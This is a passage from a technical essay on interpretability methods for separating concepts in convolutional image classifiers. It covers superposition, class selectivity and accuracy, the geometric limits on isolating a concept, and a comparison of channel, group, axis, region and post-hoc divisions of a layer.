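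A method that made every pair independent would fail the second and third rows, and one that kept all related concepts close might fail the first.

The measurements would have to come from running the rest of the network on the edited activations, or from separate detectors trained on images in which the concepts occur independently. They can't come from the method's own axes, because raising one coordinate in a rotated layer never changes another. The "moustache" axis would stay constant even if the edited activations led the rest of the network to detect a moustache.

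*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) already provides such images in Elements, a synthetic dataset. The experimenter chooses the colour, shape, texture, size and position of every object, as well as which properties go together and which ones define a class. Researchers could train networks on images in which 50%, 70% or 95% of the striped objects are red, apply each method to the same layer, and then change red striped objects to blue.

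Repainting the object in the image shows how the network should respond. Changing only the "red" direction inside the layer shows whether the method can reproduce that response without affecting the stripes. Testing sibling and parent concepts too would require images with a hierarchy of concepts, such as several kinds of stripe. Nicolson and colleagues call a concept vector entangled with a second concept if every image containing the second concept scores higher on the vector than every image without it. That definition is too strict here, because a vector could respond to red in 95% of images and still not count as entangled with red. The average size of the unwanted change would be more informative.

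Some newer models let users correct concepts at several levels. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) discovers specific concepts inside general ones without labels for the specific ones. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) extends this to deeper hierarchies, where correcting concepts can improve the model's final predictions. But the same correction can also disturb a sibling concept, so the effect on siblings should be measured separately.

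Neither Dai and colleagues nor Barton and colleagues edited an axis and measured the effect on its siblings. The results should differ between their methods. HaST-CW is designed to keep siblings closer than cousins, so an edit to "Fuji" should affect "Melrose" more than it affects a cousin. With separate blocks, an edit to "red nape" should affect other napes at most, not beaks or tails.

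## What separation costs and which division to choose

Giving similar concepts separate axes uses up dimensions, and a layer has only as many dimensions as it has channels. A late layer with 512 channels and a 7 by 7 grid can hold 512 concepts at one channel each, or 64 at eight channels each. Both limits are low, since ImageNet alone has 1,000 classes, each with its own parts, colours and textures. The 49 positions don't raise these limits, because every position uses the same channels, but concepts in different parts of an image can share channels without interfering much.

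### How much room shared directions add

A layer can hold far more concepts if their directions only have to be nearly perpendicular. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, which is 0.044 for 512 channels. Random overlaps are as often negative as positive, so they partly cancel when several concepts are active. With n other concepts active at full strength, the typical error in one concept's reading is √(n/d), or 0.14 for ten concepts in 512 channels.

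Suppose the layer stores 10,000 concepts in random directions, and a detector reports a concept whenever its reading exceeds 0.5.

| Concepts active at a position | Typical error | Chance that an absent concept reads above 0.5 | False reports among 10,000 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.02% | 2 |
| 30 | 0.24 | 2% | 190 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 13% | 1,300 |

Sharing works well with ten active concepts but breaks down with a hundred. Real layers also have less room for concepts than this suggests, because related concepts, such as "wheel" and "bicycle" in AlexNet, overlap much more than random ones, and because activations can't be negative after a ReLU. Random directions without negative entries have an average cosine similarity of 0.64, so low overlap requires either subtracting the layer's mean first or having each concept use only a few channels.

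### Why rare concepts share

Elhage and colleagues weigh the benefit of storing one more feature against the interference it causes. In a linear network, storing more features than there are dimensions is never worthwhile. A ReLU can make it worthwhile by filtering out some of the interference.

How much interference remains depends on how often features occur together. Elhage and colleagues split the expected loss by the number of active features:

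L = (1−S)ⁿ Lₙ + … + (1−S)Sⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + Sⁿ L₀

Here n is the number of features, S is the probability that a feature is absent, and L_k covers the inputs with exactly k active features. As S approaches 1, almost all the weight falls on inputs with at most one active feature, where no second feature can distort the reading.

The smallest case has two concepts and one dimension. Suppose each concept is present with probability p and, when present, its strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the network stores only the first concept, it misses the second whenever that one is present, and the average squared error is p/3. It can instead store one concept as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers. ReLUs then recover each concept exactly when it occurs alone, and errors arise only when both are present, so the average squared error is p²/3. Sharing the dimension therefore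 reduces the error from 0.033 to 0.0033 for concepts present 10% of the time, but doesn't reduce it for concepts that are always present.

Elhage and colleagues could eliminate superposition in their toy models by penalising the sum of the activations, but this raised the loss. They expect a large increase in loss in real networks with a fixed number of neurons. They also argue that reducing superposition slightly should have little effect, because training settles at a level of superposition around which the loss is nearly flat.

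### Class selectivity and accuracy

The best causal evidence on accuracy concerns a related property, class selectivity. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trained networks to be more or less selective. Their index, SI, is a channel's mean activation for the class that activates it most minus its mean for the other classes, divided by the sum of the two means. It is one of the measures that Gale and colleagues found misleadingly high. Leavitt and Morcos subtracted α times the network's average SI from the usual loss, so a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α discourages it. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

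The main test used a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has small images in 200 classes. Ordinary training gave an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. Lowering selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6%, and at 0.12 accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. Even the weakest reward for selectivity lowered accuracy significantly, and the strongest reduced it to about 25%. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about two percentage points when it fell almost to zero.

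Training against selectivity in individual channels might have only rotated it into other directions. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the rotation that maximised selectivity. This maximum was lower in the networks trained against selectivity, so the penalty had mostly removed it. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum hardly changed. Those layers may have moved their class information to other directions, where a method such as concept whitening could still find it. This exception matters because most methods for separating concepts work on late layers.

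*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023), a later study by an overlapping team, found that the effect of suppressing selectivity depends on when the suppression starts. In ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply during the first pass through the training images and fell over the next few. Strongly suppressing it in those layers from the start clearly reduced final accuracy, but starting after one pass had almost no effect. Strongly rewarding selectivity during the first few passes also reduced accuracy, so the networks did not benefit from extra selectivity even when they needed some.

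Ranadive and colleagues left the last block of layers alone because selectivity is useful there. Deleting that block's most selective channels did more damage than deleting random ones, whereas in the middle blocks it did less. Reserving channels for classes only near the end of a network may therefore do less harm than reserving them everywhere. However, Leavitt and Morcos got similar results when they applied their term to only the first three or the last three layers.

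Their accuracy figures also apply only to clean images. In a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), the same two researchers found that less selective networks coped better with natural changes to the images, while more selective ones could be better at resisting adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause mistakes. Freiesleben limits this benefit to attacks that use the network's gradients. Elhage and colleagues similarly found that, as superposition formed, their toy models became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Separation may therefore bring some robustness in exchange for lost accuracy.

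### Why selectivity is not purity

Like the mutual information score for the Class-Specific Gate, this index can be higher for a mixed channel than for a pure one. If a channel detects only fur, and fur is equally common in 100 of the 200 classes, its index is 0.34, roughly the average for Leavitt and Morcos's ordinary networks. A channel that detects both wings and runways has an index of 1 if both appear only in pictures of airplanes.

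Rewarding selectivity would therefore push the fur detector to favour one animal and leave the wings-and-runways channel unchanged. These experiments show that tying channels to single classes lowers accuracy, which helps explain the Class-Specific Gate's drop in accuracy on ImageNet. They provide little evidence about how accuracy changes when each channel represents one concept that many classes can share. Concept whitening comes closer to testing this, and it changed accuracy by less than a point on scene photographs, but it labelled only a handful of axes.

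### When a concept can be isolated

Even with unlimited channels, the layout of the activations can make separation impossible. A ReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as the set of activation vectors of all inputs that show it. They ask when one unit, or several that must all be active at once, can respond to every vector in that set and to no others.

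In two dimensions, we can draw the points on a sheet of paper, where a unit's boundary is a straight line. Suppose the sparrows lie near the left edge and everything else lies further right. Stretch one rubber band around the sparrows and another around all the other points. If the two enclosed areas are clearly apart, a straight line fits between them and one unit is enough. The general condition is

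Conv(C) ∩ closure(Conv(D)) = ∅

where C is the concept, D is everything else, and Conv, the convex hull, is the area inside the rubber band. The closure adds any missing edge points, and ∅ means that the two areas have no point in common.

Now put the sparrows at the centre, (0, 0), and four other groups at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). A unit's score before the ReLU is ax + by + c. Its average over the four outer groups is c, which is also its score at the centre. Any unit that responds to sparrows must therefore respond to at least one other group. But two units with scores 1 − x − y and 1 + x + y can isolate the sparrows together. Both are positive at the centre, and at every outer point one of them is negative. Each unit alone responds to sparrows and two other groups, so both are polysemantic, yet the pair is pure. For a finite number of units, the condition is weaker:

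Conv(C) ∩ closure(D) = ∅

Only the area inside the concept's own rubber band has to be free of other points.

A subtype inside its parent often fails to meet even this condition. Suppose the birds fill a disc and the sparrows are scattered among them. Any convex region that contains all the sparrows then also contains other birds, and adding units doesn't help, because the region where all the units are active is always convex. If the sparrows instead fill a smaller disc in the middle, other birds come right up to its edge, so a finite number of units can't separate the sparrows exactly, but enough units can approximate the edge as closely as we like. Separating birds from airplanes can be much easier, because the unit doesn't have to exclude any birds.

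These limits apply to units that must be active together in one layer. A later layer can combine several regions, and further training can move the sparrow representations to where they are easier to isolate. The theorems also show only that suitable units could exist, and training may not produce them.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested the idea on sparse autoencoders trained on eight clusters of points in two dimensions. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single unit had an F1 score of 0.405, and seven units together had a score of 0.887. F1 combines the share of a concept's points that the units find with the share of their responses that are correct, and 1 is perfect. These figures come from the best of ten training runs and are not typical results. With image features from the transformer DINOv3, five units raised the score for "tench", a kind of fish, from 0.446 to 0.768. However,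 for most of the real concepts tested, the best score overall came from a single unit in an autoencoder that keeps only its k strongest activations.

They did not test convolutional channels, but a channel followed by a ReLU also divides its inputs with a flat boundary, so the same geometry should apply. Each member of a channel group could then be used to exclude a different neighbour. The compositional CNN and Concept Group Learning instead train the members of a group to respond alike, so the members have much the same boundary.

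If groups may overlap, the number of possible groups is hardly a limit. A layer with 512 channels can be divided into 64 non-overlapping groups of eight, but it contains more than 10¹⁷ different sets of eight. Whether any of those sets isolates a useful concept depends on where the channels' boundaries lie.

### Cancellation between channels

Another possible cost comes from how a classifier combines its channels. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) turned each channel's response to an image back into a picture by sending the channel's activations backwards through the unchanged network, adjusting only the contrast and brightness of the signals along the way. Training sets these adjustments so that the weighted sum of the channels' pictures resembles the original image.

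In four convolutional networks, pictures from single deep channels showed the whole scene but differed in texture, colour and emphasis. Shu then weighted the pictures by how much each channel counts for or against a class. The channels with positive weights and those with negative weights each produced a picture of both the object and its background. When Shu added the two pictures, the background largely disappeared.

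Shu explains this by writing each channel's picture V as a shared scene B and a remainder δ:

Vᵢ = CᵢB + δᵢ

Σ wᵢVᵢ = B Σ wᵢCᵢ + Σ wᵢδᵢ

wᵢ is the channel's weight for the class, and Cᵢ is the strength of the scene in its picture. Suppose one channel shows the scene at strength 5 and a bird's head at 2, and another shows the scene at 5 and a branch at 1. With weights of 1 and −1, the scene cancels, leaving the head at 2 and the branch at −1. Shu calls this destructive interference, after waves that cancel each other. Unlike interference between concept readings, this cancellation helps the classifier.

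If this account is right, deleting a channel could change a prediction even if that channel had nothing to do with the object. Without the second channel in the example, the whole scene would count towards the class.

The evidence for cancellation is suggestive but depends heavily on the method. The training objective rewards pictures that resemble the whole image. When Shu added a mild penalty for spread-out pictures, the pictures became more concentrated and the reconstruction stayed about as accurate, so the experimenter partly chooses how much of the scene a channel seems to contain. The contrast adjustment also removes most of the difference between strongly and weakly active channels before the class weights are applied, so the class pictures may not match the channels' real contributions to the score.

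An ablation test connects the pictures to the network's behaviour. Shu took one photograph of a Birman cat and ranked the channels by how much of their pictures' energy lay on the tail. The same ranking then determined which channels to remove for every test image of a Birman. With 70% of the channels gone, the average probability of "Birman" was:

| Channels removed first | Probability of "Birman" |
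|---|---|
| Most concentrated on the tail | 0.61 |
| Random | 0.83 |
| Least concentrated on the tail | 0.88 |

The ranking gives some information about which channels matter, and it holds for other photographs. But the test covers only one body part of one breed, and it doesn't show that channels cancel each other. A direct test would remove channels with negative weights and check whether changes to the background then affect the class score more.

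Shu also found a lot of redundancy. Removing 90% of the final-layer channels of ConvNeXt-Base, a recent convolutional network, and training a new linear classifier on the rest lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.5 points on four image collections. For much of the range up to 90% removal, channels chosen at random did nearly as well as carefully chosen ones. Reserving some channels in such a layer for named concepts may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly. But the redundancy also makes it harder to confine a concept to those channels, because many others probably contain copies of its information.

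### The divisions compared

The table assumes a layer with 512 channels and a 7 by 7 grid.

| Division | Labels needed | Number of concepts | Concepts in the same place | Similar concepts | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole channel | Usually class labels | Up to 512 | Separable, unless channels compete for each position | Exclusive channels duplicate shared parts | Retraining, with anything from a small gain to a large loss in accuracy |
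| Channel group | Class labels; none for concepts | 64 groups of 8, or 16 of 32 | Often end up in one group | Often end up in one group | Retraining, usually with a loss of about a point |
| Rotated axis | Example images for each concept; none for some methods | Up to 512, though usually few have labels | Separable if their directions differ | Perpendicular axes fit poorly without spare dimensions | Usually short retraining, with little change in accuracy |
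| Region | None, class labels or concept labels | No fixed limit, but at most 49 at once if each position has one owner | Not separable by position alone | Separable only if the layer can tell them apart | None for factorisation; retraining for most other methods |
| Later splitting | Class labels or none | Can exceed 512 | Separable if they have different inputs | Separable only if they have different inputs | Output unchanged by rewiring; approximate with sparse autoencoders |

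Later splitting can exceed 512 concepts because it adds channels, so it pays for separation in size instead of accuracy.

### Which division suits which purpose

Splitting after training is a good first step for finding out why a classifier already in use made a mistake, because it needs no retraining. If only a few channels look suspicious, rewiring is the safer choice. A sparse autoencoder makes more sense when the concepts are unknown or spread over much of the layer, provided its reconstruction error is small for the images in question.

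Rotated axes are better for checking a specific suspicion, such as whether a skin-lesion classifier relies on the patient's age. They need only example pictures of the concept, and the rest of the network can still use the whole layer. They are a poor fit for concepts that nearly always appear together, where the separately adjusted vectors of Erogullari and colleagues are more flexible.

When the goal is to delete everything a network uses to recognise a class, reserved channels have the most direct support, which comes from the experiment that deleted the "plane" filters. They are less suitable for colours and textures, because many classes share those features. A small set of shared channels, as in QPM, is better for a new classifier whose decisions people need to understand, because shared features let people compare classes.

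Dividing by region is the obvious choice for finding where the evidence lies, for example whether a bird classifier used the beak or the branch. It also combines well with the other divisions. A model could first find the beak and then use separate axes for its colour and shape, so that "red" and "beak" don't compete for the same position.

Channel groups are most useful for exploring varied concepts without concept labels. They are a poor choice for deleting a concept, because much of it may lie outside its main group.

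### The missing comparison

Most existing comparisons are between methods in the same family. Guo and colleagues retested the Class-Specific Gate against their own way of assigning filters to classes, and Barton and colleagues compared two forms of whitening. Methods from different families are hard to compare because they were tested with different networks, layers, images and measures. For example, we can't directly compare a one-point loss from channel groups on six kinds of animal with the loss from rotated axes on scene photographs.

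A fair test would apply all five divisions to the same layer of the same trained network, using the same concepts. These should include pairs that appear in the same place, such as "red" and "beak", and closely related pairs, such as two kinds of beak. The control would be an ordinary network given the same amount of extra training, and each method would need several runs. The test should measure accuracy, how much of each concept remains outside the part of the representation reserved for it, and how much removing that concept affects the others.

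They should also repeat the test with 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. If the capacity argument is right, networks with exclusive channels should lose accuracy fastest as the layer shrinks, and sharing channels should do the most harm to concepts that often appear together. If accuracy barely changes until very few channels remain, the kind of redundancy Shu found would be the more likely explanation.
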